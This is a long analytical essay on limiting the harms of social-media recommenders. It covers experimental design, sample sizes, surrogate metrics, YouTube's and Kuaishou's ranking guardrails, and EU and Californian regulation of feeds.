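Before setting a limit on an outcome, a platform should find out whether its ranker affects that outcome. Comparing users who saw heated posts with users who saw calm ones won't show this, because the ranker determined who saw which and may have shown more heated posts to people already drawn to extremist content.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions by coin flip and then using a standard significance test to compare the outcomes of the two groups. They designed the test for labels that a prediction might alter, but it works equally well for a repercussion that is either 0 or 1. They estimate the number of people needed in each group as

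N = 3.841 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where α₀ and α₁ are the shares of people with the outcome after each prediction, and 3.841 is the value that the test statistic must exceed at the 5% level.

With the running example's rates of 20% and 50%, N is about 19. That is too low for planning, because a typical result at this size only just reaches significance, so the test misses the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power) takes about twice as many people, or 40 per group. If the rates were 20% and 21%, it would take about 25,600 per group.

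Gower-Winter and Krempl call the cases that a given budget can't resolve "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, ten people per group were enough when the two rates were far apart, but even 10,000 were too few when the rates were nearly equal. They also tried the test on real data from Zozotown, a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but the test found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in 9% of random samples of 10,000 records and 52% of samples of 100,000.

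Detection improved after most of the records without a click were discarded, so that half of the remaining records had one. The effect was then detected in 23% of samples of 1,000 records, up from 5%. But a platform still has to show items to a great many people to collect the 500 clicks in such a sample. For rare repercussions, the number of harmful outcomes in the data matters much more than the number of records.

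The test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in roughly the same way. If heated posts pushed half of users towards extremist content and the other half away from it by the same amount, the two groups being compared would have equal averages and the test would detect no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their method can therefore detect an effect but can't rule one out. They suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate when effects are subtle, experiments are costly or unethical, and no other method can detect the effects. That seems too strict for feeds, since most measured effects are small, but a platform shouldn't treat a null result as permission to deploy.

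### Logs, surveys and text classifiers

Logs are the easiest source of outcomes to collect. They cover every user and don't require anyone to answer questions, but they don't record what happens off the platform. The outcome must also be defined for every user. The share of a user's posts that are toxic is undefined for someone who posts nothing, and the ranker influences who posts. Counting each user's toxic posts, with zero for people who wrote none, avoids this problem. Because that count also falls when people leave, the platform should report it alongside the number of users who stayed.

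Measuring attitudes requires surveys, which are expensive. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit 9,386 participants and spent over $400,000, mostly on finding people rather than paying them for answers. The final survey received only 3,739 responses. The team also put one question in participants' feeds each week, such as whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. They detected no effects with these questions, possibly because few people answered. Piccardi and colleagues did detect changes using questions in the feed, so the format can work when enough people respond.

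Text classifiers might make it possible to measure attitudes without asking people. Weber and colleagues use a sentiment score, a program's rating of how positive or negative a text is, as their example of a stand-in for polarization, and note that researchers have proposed many other indicators. Sentiment is a poor stand-in because it is a single level, while affective polarization is a gap between two feelings. Someone who rates their own side at 80 degrees and the other at 40 is as polarized as someone who rates them at 60 and 20, but the second person probably writes gloomier posts. Judged by sentiment, a cheerful post that mocks the other party would also look less polarized than a sad post about a flood.

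Even classifiers built for the purpose can measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. They dropped others, including one for profanity, that flagged too many constructive comments. If a platform had used the nuance score as its outcome, a ranker that encouraged long rants could have passed. A platform should at least check that a classifier's scores change along with survey answers when the ranking changes. A correlation across users is weaker evidence, because people who differ in polarization also differ in many other ways.

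### What non-response does

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 53% of eligible participants completed at least one of the two later surveys. The rate was about the same with the new rankers as with the platforms' own, which is some reassurance that missing responses didn't bias the comparison between them. The average among respondents could still differ from the average among all eligible participants.

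Suppose 400 of 1,000 users would report a harmful experience if asked, and the limit is 35%. If 40% of the harmed users answer and 60% of the others do, the platform receives 160 reports of harm among 520 answers, or 31%. The ranker passes, although the true rate is 40%. A larger survey would only make the platform more confident in the wrong number. Without assumptions about the 480 people who didn't answer, the platform can conclude only that the rate is between 16% and 64%.

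Limits that compare two rankers are less vulnerable to this error, which partly cancels if the same kinds of people fail to answer under both. For a limit set as a fixed maximum, the best remedy is to pick a random sample of the people who didn't answer and pursue them with reminders and higher payments. Platforms are well placed to do this because, as Shiffman describes, they can already identify users who meet some criterion and invite them to a study by email or through the app. Shiffman proposes opening that process to outside researchers.

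### Stand-ins for slow outcomes

Some outcomes take longer to appear than a platform is willing to wait, so the platform can use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later one. For example, it might use the extremist accounts people follow in their first two weeks with a new ranker to predict their contact with extremist content over a year. Engineers often combine several early measures into a surrogate index, which is the later outcome as predicted by a model trained on data from past users.

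*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind such an index. Surrogacy means that once we know a user's early measures, knowing which ranker they had doesn't help us predict the late outcome. Comparability means the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the old data. The paper shows a clear violation of surrogacy in real experiments. In a feed, surrogacy would fail if a new ranker showed people more extremist posts without leading them to follow anyone, because contact would rise while follows stayed flat.

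For engagement, surrogates have a fairly good record. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 tests at Netflix. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But the surrogate identified only 79% of the changes that had a significant benefit after 63 days in one analysis, and 65% in another. Both findings can hold if most tests show no significant effect, because agreeing on those is easy. If one test in ten has a real effect and the surrogate misses a third of these, the two methods still agree in about 97% of tests.

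Participants in the industry workshop thought that effects rarely change sign over time, but they named changes to signals of content quality as one exception. A repercussion limit would often require such changes. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. Both reversals were in engagement, and whether harms reverse in the same way is an open question. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

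A surrogate learned by observing users, without an experiment, is even weaker. People with a lot of free time are active both this week and next year, so activity in the two periods is correlated even if neither causes the other.

A platform may not be able to tell by testing whether its surrogate works. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) found that violations of the assumptions behind a surrogate can be large enough to ruin the estimate and still too small to detect. In data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, an estimate based on a surrogate was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. A diagnostic test detected the problem in 11% of trials. The diagnostic did detect the violation in a second dataset, which had 14 million users.

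Chen recommends prediction-powered inference, which measures the late outcome for a random subset of people and uses it to correct the predictions. Suppose the predicted repercussion averages 0.30 across all users. In a random subset, the prediction averages 0.31 and the measured outcome 0.36, so the predictions are 0.05 too low there. The corrected estimate for everyone is 0.35. If the subset is large enough, the correction works even when the prediction model is poor, though a poor model does little to reduce the number of outcomes that must be measured. The subset has to be random. Users who joined the experiment first may differ from later ones, so they are not a substitute, even though their outcomes arrive first. Confidence intervals can also be unreliable when outcomes are rare. In a sample of 30,000 with few purchases, Chen's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85%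 of the time.

### How many people it takes

The polarization effects in field experiments are around 0.03 standard deviations. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, with 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For d = 0.03, n is about 17,400. Halving the effect quadruples the number, and a limit that protects several groups separately needs this many people in each.

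Most of the variation in a survey comes from lasting differences between people, which a platform can adjust for by also surveying them before the change. If r is the correlation between people's answers in the two surveys, this adjustment multiplies n by 1 − r². The table shows the people needed per group for two invented values of r.

| Design | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One survey, after the change | 17,400 | 17,400 |
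| Surveys before and after, comparing each person's change | 17,400 | 7,000 |
| Surveys before and after, adjusting for the first | 13,100 | 6,300 |
| One survey before and two after, adjusting for the first | 8,700 | 4,500 |

Other facts about users, such as age or past activity, help in the same way, but they must date from before the change because the ranker may have altered anything recorded later. If these facts explain 10% of the remaining variation, the platform needs 10% fewer people.

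Stray and colleagues could detect the effect they reported, 0.027 standard deviations, only because they surveyed the same people repeatedly. With 3,739 final responses, a simple comparison between the new rankers and the control group would have had a standard error of about 0.036 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect.

Non-response pushes the required enrolment back up. To get 6,300 complete answers per group at a completion rate of 53%, a platform has to enrol about 11,900 people per group. Two groups would cost about a million dollars at roughly what Stray and colleagues spent per participant. A platform that recruits its own users would pay far less.

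These figures are for detecting harm, but enforcing a limit requires evidence that harm stays below the threshold. A study with 1,000 people per group would miss a rise in polarization of 0.03 standard deviations about 90% of the time, so a finding of "no significant harm" would be weak evidence that the limit had been met. If a new ranker actually has no effect, a platform needs about 13,700 people per group in a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 0.03 or more with 95% confidence. The rule should therefore require the platform to show that the upper confidence bound on harm is below the limit.

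### Privacy and group membership

A record that links what people saw to their later contact with extremist content is sensitive, and adding their politics or health makes it more sensitive. Platforms often don't know who belongs to the group that a limit protects. They can ask users, which brings back the problem of non-response, or guess from behaviour, which introduces errors. Suppose the average repercussion is 0.50 inside a group and 0.30 outside it. If a fifth of the people whom the platform assigns to the group don't belong there, the measured average is 0.46, and the ranker could appear to meet a limit of 0.48 when it actually exceeds it.

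In *Not Just Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues (2024) advise deciding early whether a measure applies to individuals or groups, and whether groups can overlap, as women and young people do. Splitting the data by more attributes leaves fewer records in each group.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person, makes small groups even harder to measure. Noise of about three people is negligible in a count from a group of 100,000, but it shifts the rate in a group of 50 by six percentage points. Ekstrand and colleagues also warn that training a model with such noise can worsen biases in the data. An outside enforcer can avoid some of these problems by having the platform run an agreed test on its own servers and release only the bound. The enforcer would still have to trust the platform's logging unless it had access to a random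 sample of the underlying records.

### The reference feed and checks after release

A threshold set at "no worse than now" needs a reference policy, the ranker whose average repercussion defines τ. If the reference is always the previous model and each update may add up to 0.01, ten updates can add 0.10. Keeping a small random group of users on one fixed ranker, and using that group as the reference, prevents this buildup.

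Keeping a group of users on a reference feed separates the ranker's effect from that of outside events. Suppose an election campaign raises contact with extremist content from 0.38 to 0.45 among users on the reference feed, and from 0.36 to 0.43 among users of the current ranker. The current ranker would then exceed a fixed maximum of 0.40, even though its users still have less contact with extremist content than the reference group. A regulator who cares about the ranker's own contribution should compare the two groups, while one who wants the platform to compensate for dangerous periods should keep the fixed maximum.

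The reference group is also an imperfect baseline, because its members still follow accounts that earlier rankers led them to and read posts by authors who respond to the current ranker. A frozen ranker also becomes outdated, so users may leave it for reasons unrelated to harm. Replacing the reference every year or two, and measuring the old and new references together for a period, seems a reasonable compromise.

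After release, the platform must keep checking, because users, posts and the ranker all change. Ekstrand and colleagues recommend regular audits, partly to detect the loss of earlier improvements. But if a ranker is exactly at its limit and the platform tests fresh records each week at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Checking a growing dataset and stopping at the first significant result also raises the false alarm rate, as Chen notes. Anytime-valid methods solve this by using margins wide enough to hold at every check simultaneously, but they react more slowly to a real breach.

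A 90-day outcome can't reveal a breach until three months after the first users encounter the classifier. Surrogates are most useful during that wait. An early rise in follows of extremist accounts is a good reason to pause a rollout and investigate, even though seeing no rise would not be enough to approve one.

### Which data each limit requires

The cheapest limits in the table need no outcomes at all, and the most demanding need experiments that run for months.

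| Limit | Data required |
|---|---|
| Cap on the share of a type of post | The ranker's outputs and a reliable way to classify posts |
| Limit on churn | Both models' outputs for the same users |
| Maximum average repercussion | Features, outputs, logged probabilities from a randomized ranker, and each user's outcome over a fixed window |
| Maximum for a vulnerable group | The same record, plus group membership and enough users in the group |
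| Maximum gap between two groups | The same record, with enough users in both groups |
| Maximum for the worst-affected 1% | The same record for many more users, and a known maximum for the outcome |
| No worse than a reference feed | A random group of users on the reference feed, measured over the same period |
| Maximum polarization | Surveys of thousands of people before and after the change, and a follow-up of people who didn't answer |
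| Maximum for an outcome that takes a year | Early measures for everyone, the late outcome for a random subset, and a long trial |
| Cap on the share of people harmed | A randomized experiment, a yes-or-no outcome, and features that distinguish users |

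## Do platforms and regulators enforce such limits today?

Platforms enforce limits on their recommenders, and at YouTube software adjusts the ranking every day to stay within them. But the limits YouTube has described are minimums for its own metrics rather than maximums for what happens to users afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce harm from their feeds but sets no numerical limit on that harm. California's law on feeds for minors sets a limit of an hour a day, but it applies to time spent rather than to any effect of the feed.

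### YouTube's guardrails

A guardrail is a minimum or maximum that a platform sets for a secondary metric while it improves a primary one. Unrelated changes, such as a new model architecture, can push a secondary metric past its guardrail, and engineers then have to retune the ranking by hand for each experiment. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how YouTube automated this with a system called Automated Constraint Targeting. ACT adds one adjustable weight to the ranking formula for each secondary metric and solves

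minimize w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ², subject to Sᵢ(W) ≥ εᵢ for every i,

where W is the list of weights, Sᵢ(W) is the level of metric i when YouTube ranks with those weights, and εᵢ is its minimum. If all the weights are zero, the original scores don't change, so the smallest weights that work are also the ones that alter the ranking least.

ACT must estimate Sᵢ(W) before any user sees the new ranking. For a small share of requests, YouTube picks two random videos from the candidates and shows them in prominent positions. This random choice provides the overlap that such estimates need. ACT later scores both videos with the proposed weights and averages the metric over the higher-scoring video from each pair. If the metric is likes, the estimate is the share of these higher-scoring videos that users liked.

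Suppose a guardrail requires at least half of the recommended videos to be calm, and each of 1,000 random pairs contains one calm and one heated video. Without adjustment, the calm video wins 400 pairs. Adding 0.05 to the score of every calm video flips the 60 pairs in which the calm video trailed by less than 0.05, raising its share to 46%. Adding 0.10 instead flips 110 pairs, raising the share to 51%. If ACT tries weights in steps of 0.05, it picks 0.10, the smallest weight that meets the requirement.

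The number of combinations of weights grows exponentially with the number of metrics, so ACT can search small groups of related weights together. In production, YouTube tunes one weight at a time because its guardrail metrics are only weakly correlated. When Chang and colleagues reversed the tuning order for two metrics, they got the same weight for the first. YouTube repeats the whole process regularly, for example daily, and creates a separate formula for each experiment so that no experimental model can appear better by sacrificing a secondary metric.

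To test ACT, the team changed a model in a way known to lower a metric they describe only as a video property. In a live experiment, the metric fell by 13.40% with a weight that engineers had set by hand and by 2.25% with ACT. A second metric, which concerns video formats, rose by 0.39% with the hand-set weight and by a statistically insignificant 0.03% with ACT.

ACT therefore removed about five sixths of the first drop. The remaining drop is almost three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves that metric. Its confidence interval, 2.18% to 2.32%, rules out chance in the live test as the explanation.

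Across 100 past experiments, the correlation between ACT's estimates and the live changes was 0.82, so the estimates account for about two thirds of the variation in the live results. Chang and colleagues take this to confirm that the core mechanism is reliable. It is good evidence that ACT can identify the better of two rankings. But enforcing a limit also requires predicting the size of a change, which a correlation doesn't measure. If every live drop were twice the predicted one, the correlation would be perfect and the platform would still miss its minimums.

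### Watch time and other reactions on a short-video app

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system, developed mostly at Kuaishou, that also starts from a constrained problem. The goal is to maximize total watch time in a session while keeping likes, shares and other interactions above set minimums. Every video produces some watch time, but a user may watch dozens of videos without sharing one, so a model that learns from the sum of these signals learns mostly about watch time.

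Cai and colleagues first train a separate model to maximize interactions alone. They then train the main model to increase watch time while staying close to the first model. With one interaction model π₂, the main model aims for

π(video) ∝ π₂(video) · exp(A / λ),

where A is the extra watch time expected from this video compared with the model's usual choice, and λ sets how closely the main model has to follow π₂. Suppose π₂ picks video 1 with probability 60% and video 2 with probability 40%, and A is 0 for video 1 and 1 for video 2. With λ = 1, the main model picks video 2 64% of the time. With λ = 10, it picks video 2 only 42% of the time.

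The team randomly split users of a popular short-video platform into groups, trained each model for a couple of days, and then compared the models for a day. The table shows changes relative to the platform's default ranker.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
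| Two stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

On this platform, changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions count as statistically significant. By that standard, the two-stage method improved watch time, shares and downloads without a significant loss of comments, and the platform adopted it. But the training does not use the minimums from the original problem. Engineers choose λ by hand, and no step checks whether comments or shares stay above a set minimum, so in practice the method works more like a penalty than a limit.

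In a test on Kuaishou's published data, one of the recorded reactions was "hate", which appeared in only 0.048% of the records. Optimizing the combined reward increased clicks, likes, comments and watch time relative to a model that imitated the old recommender, but it also increased the estimated rate of "hate" by 28%. The two-stage method improved the same four metrics and cut "hate" by 19%. So a ranker can do better on every common metric while a rare negative one gets much worse, and a platform that wants to limit a rare harm has to measure it separately.

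### What these guardrails leave out

Pressing the "hate" button is still an immediate reaction to a video, not a later effect on the user. Chang and colleagues mention "responsibility" among the objectives of modern recommenders but don't reveal what YouTube's guardrails measure, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the guardrails concern harm.

ACT would also need changes before it could limit a repercussion. Its estimate assumes that each metric is an average of something recorded for each video, such as likes, but contact with extremist content over 90 days is recorded for each user. YouTube could instead use a proxy recorded for each video, such as whether the viewer followed an extremist account right after watching, but this proxy would miss effects that build up over many videos.

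ACT also offers no guarantee with a stated failure probability. It accepts any weights whose estimate is at or above the minimum, with no margin for error, and it uses the same data to choose the weights and to check them. In the example with 1,000 pairs, calm videos won 51%, but the true share could easily be below half. For 95% confidence that the true share is at least half, ACT would have to require calm videos to win at least 526 of the 1,000 pairs.

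YouTube can collect far more than 1,000 pairs, so sampling error may be small in practice. A margin for it also wouldn't have prevented the remaining 2.25% drop if the drop arose because random pairs don't accurately predict how people respond to a whole page. In that case, it is better to compare predictions with live results, as Chang and colleagues did, and raise the minimum by the typical shortfall.

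TikTok has a safeguard aimed more directly at harm. Its "dispersion" models avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that TikTok allows but that may be harmful if someone watches them repeatedly (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). This is a limit on content, and TikTok doesn't publish how much repetition it tolerates. In its risk report, TikTok says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

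TikTok could measure what this kind of safeguard does for users because it had withheld such protections from a control group of about 10% of them, according to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). The control group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022. TikTok had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide.

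The hardest objection to keeping a group of users on a reference feed is that it withholds a protection that may work. But without such a group, a platform can't show that the protection works. The group's size is easier to criticize, because tens of thousands of people are enough to detect even quite small average effects, and a tenth of TikTok's users is far more than that. A platform could also exclude users it knows to be vulnerable, though it would then learn less about the people it most needs to protect.

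### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they deploy any functionality likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk.

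Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures", which may include testing and adapting the recommender. Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit that ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under Article 38, users must have at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling.

Parts of this resemble a repercussion constraint, because the duties concern effects on people and some of the assessment must happen before deployment. But Articles 34 and 35 set no threshold, name no outcome that every platform must measure and require no particular level of confidence. A platform can therefore call a risk "medium" without giving a number that could prove wrong.

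Isola explains that TikTok's 2025 assessment gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", medium-high before mitigation and medium after it. To support the second rating, TikTok pointed to removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

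The problem is wider than TikTok. After the first round of risk reports, the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD criticized the lack of data on whether mitigation measures work. Their *From First to Second Iteration* makes measurability one of four benchmarks for judging the second round.

### The Commission's cases

The European Commission enforces these duties for the largest platforms. In 2026 it issued several preliminary findings that concern minors or the design of feeds:

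| Month | Platform | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommender |
| April | Facebook and Instagram | Access by children under 13 |
| July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scroll |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

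Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can answer before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the maximum fine for Meta at $12 billion.

The February case came closest to naming a repercussion. The European Commission criticized TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok can record both numbers for each user, and smaller values are plausibly better, so either could serve as R. The Commission suggested design changes, such as disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective screen-time breaks, rather than setting a maximum for either number.

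The November case concerns the recommender itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, reasoning that such videos can do harm through repetition.

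Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Martin reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. That would probably improve the feed in some respects, but selecting tweets by Twitter users' stated preferences filtered out attacks on their own side much more than attacks on their opponents.

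Officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't design around them. That makes sense for an investigation but would be a problem for a limit, because a platform can't check a new ranker against a test it doesn't know. A regulator could solve this by publishing the outcome it measures, the time window and the threshold, while keeping secret which accounts and videos it will sample.

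The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, from September 2026, would be more specific, but it is mainly about design. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, it would ban designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Children aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account" that a parent sets up. These accounts would be limited to one hour a day, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*.

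The proposed KIDS Act would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Under a literal reading, a platform could comply by adding one minor non-engagement signal to its ranker. The Commission has since proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

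### California's law on feeds for minors

The California law SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors a personalized feed based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also limits minors to an hour a day on such feeds by default. On 5 August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block these rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

Meta, TikTok and YouTube had argued that choosing what to show is speech, which the First Amendment protects. The judge accepted that moderation can be expressive, because barring self-harm content is a value judgment. But he described a personalized feed, which a platform produces by predicting what will keep users scrolling, as "merely a mirror" of their perceived interests.

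The judge also refused to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In September, the companies took their case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). The state replied in October that personalized feeds are addictive and cause "an array of harms to children" (MediaPost's *California To Court*, 2026). Meanwhile, California enacted another law, which bars personalized accounts with addictive features for teenagers, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

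The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has sided with the companies on SB 976. Writing for the group in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) argues that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts from other users. A repercussion constraint would restrict this right less, since teenagers could keep their recommendations as long as the measured harm stayed below the limit.

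But the judge's reasoning could make some repercussion constraints harder to defend in court. A legal limit on users' contact with extremist content requires the state to define extremist content, and a platform that ranks videos to meet that limit is making the kind of value judgment he treated as expressive. A limit on night-time use would probably be easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the videos' content.

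Time spent is easy to measure, but a one-hour daily limit is a poor substitute for a limit on effects. A teenager can see many videos about self-harm within that hour, and another can go over the limit by spending two hours learning the guitar.

### Comparing a feed with a reference feed

*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes a standard that regulators could measure platforms against without deciding which content is harmful. The standard is a baseline feed, meaning what the user would see without filtering. On Twitter, this could be the chronological timeline. The platform may filter as it likes, as long as the content of its feed remains similar to that of the baseline. An auditor can check this by giving the algorithm inputs and examining its outputs, without seeing the code or any private information about users.

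The idea builds on *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020), which observes that information influences decisions such as how people vote or whether they get vaccinated. Similarity between feeds therefore has to depend on what people could learn from them, and two feeds can be similar even if they share no posts.

A simple version of such a test could count heated posts. Suppose 14 of the 35 posts in the baseline feed are heated, compared with 21 of 35 in the filtered one. That difference could be due to chance. If the same shares held across ten pairs of feeds (140 of 350 posts against 210 of 350), chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The auditor can choose a failure probability, as in a test of repercussions, and doesn't have to wait months for an outcome.

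Cen and colleagues show that a platform can meet the requirement without losing much performance. According to the 2020 paper, the requirement also gives platforms a reason to add more diverse content. Both results come from mathematical analysis, not from measurements of a live feed.

The main weakness of this audit is that it can fail a feed for helpful differences from the timeline as well as harmful ones. The browser extension that removed 91% of hostile posts from people's feeds made them feel warmer towards the other party, but it would probably fail because the resulting feed differs so much from the timeline. A platform could also shift a chronological baseline by influencing whom people follow, as X's algorithm did.

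A different baseline could avoid some of this. Cen and colleagues intend their baseline to be flexible and driven by the user, so someone could choose one with little hostility. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) suggests using the feed the platform would build from the user's interests alone, ignoring its own preferences. Its results require only that each user have some fixed reference feed. But a feed built only from predicted interests could be the kind the Commission objects to at TikTok.

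### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can measure exposure quite well. The Commission's investigators did so for TikTok, and one official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The experiments with browser extensions measured effects on attitudes without the platforms' cooperation, though only on computers and among volunteers.

Data from the platforms would fill some of these gaps. The DSA gives researchers a right to request it, and according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, research with such data is expected to provide more evidence on which mitigation measures work. But access has caused conflict. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that in October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data.

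None of this lets an outsider evaluate a new ranker before users see it, which requires the ranker and a log of the old ranker's probabilities. The auditors that platforms must hire under Article 37 are best placed to run such a test, because they have a right to "all relevant data and premises". But they audit once a year, while a system like YouTube's may change its formula daily. They would therefore have to check the testing procedure and a random sample of past decisions, rather than each version of the ranker.

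*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) examines the first yearly risk report by the European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators that advises the Commission. It argues that the Board should scrutinize platforms' assessments and draw on research by academics and civil society.

### Who should set the threshold?

Platforms have the best information for choosing τ. They know how much a metric normally fluctuates, what they would lose under a stricter limit and when an outcome no longer means what it used to. They can also respond within a day, while the Commission spent two and a half years building the tools for its TikTok investigation. But a platform earns money from engagement, so it has a reason to choose a threshold its current ranker already meets. If the threshold is also secret, nobody else will notice when the platform raises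 it.

A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest and can require the same measurement from every platform, which makes the results comparable. Choosing the threshold is hard because small effects on attitudes leave little room between one that allows every ranker and one that blocks them all. A government could also use a limit on a political outcome to suppress opponents, which seems to me a good reason to restrict legal limits to outcomes such as compulsive use, symptoms of depression or contact with content that is already illegal.

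Letting users choose accommodates people who want different things from a feed. The DSA's option without profiling and the controls tested by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues both do this to some extent. It works less well for people who are drawn to content that harms them, and the Commission found TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. Users also can't choose what their friends and favourite authors see, so they have no protection from spillover. A user can ask for fewer heated posts, but τ applies to an average over many people, so nobody can verify from one person's history that their expected repercussion is below 0.40.

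Regulators, platforms and users could share the work of setting these limits. A regulator could name the outcome, the group, the time window and the largest acceptable failure probability, and require that no new ranker do worse than a reference feed. The platform would propose any stricter threshold, publish it and explain every change, and an auditor would check the test. Users could then set tighter limits on their own exposure. The DSA's yearly assessments and audits already give regulators much of what they need for this, but regulators would have to start requiring numerical limits.
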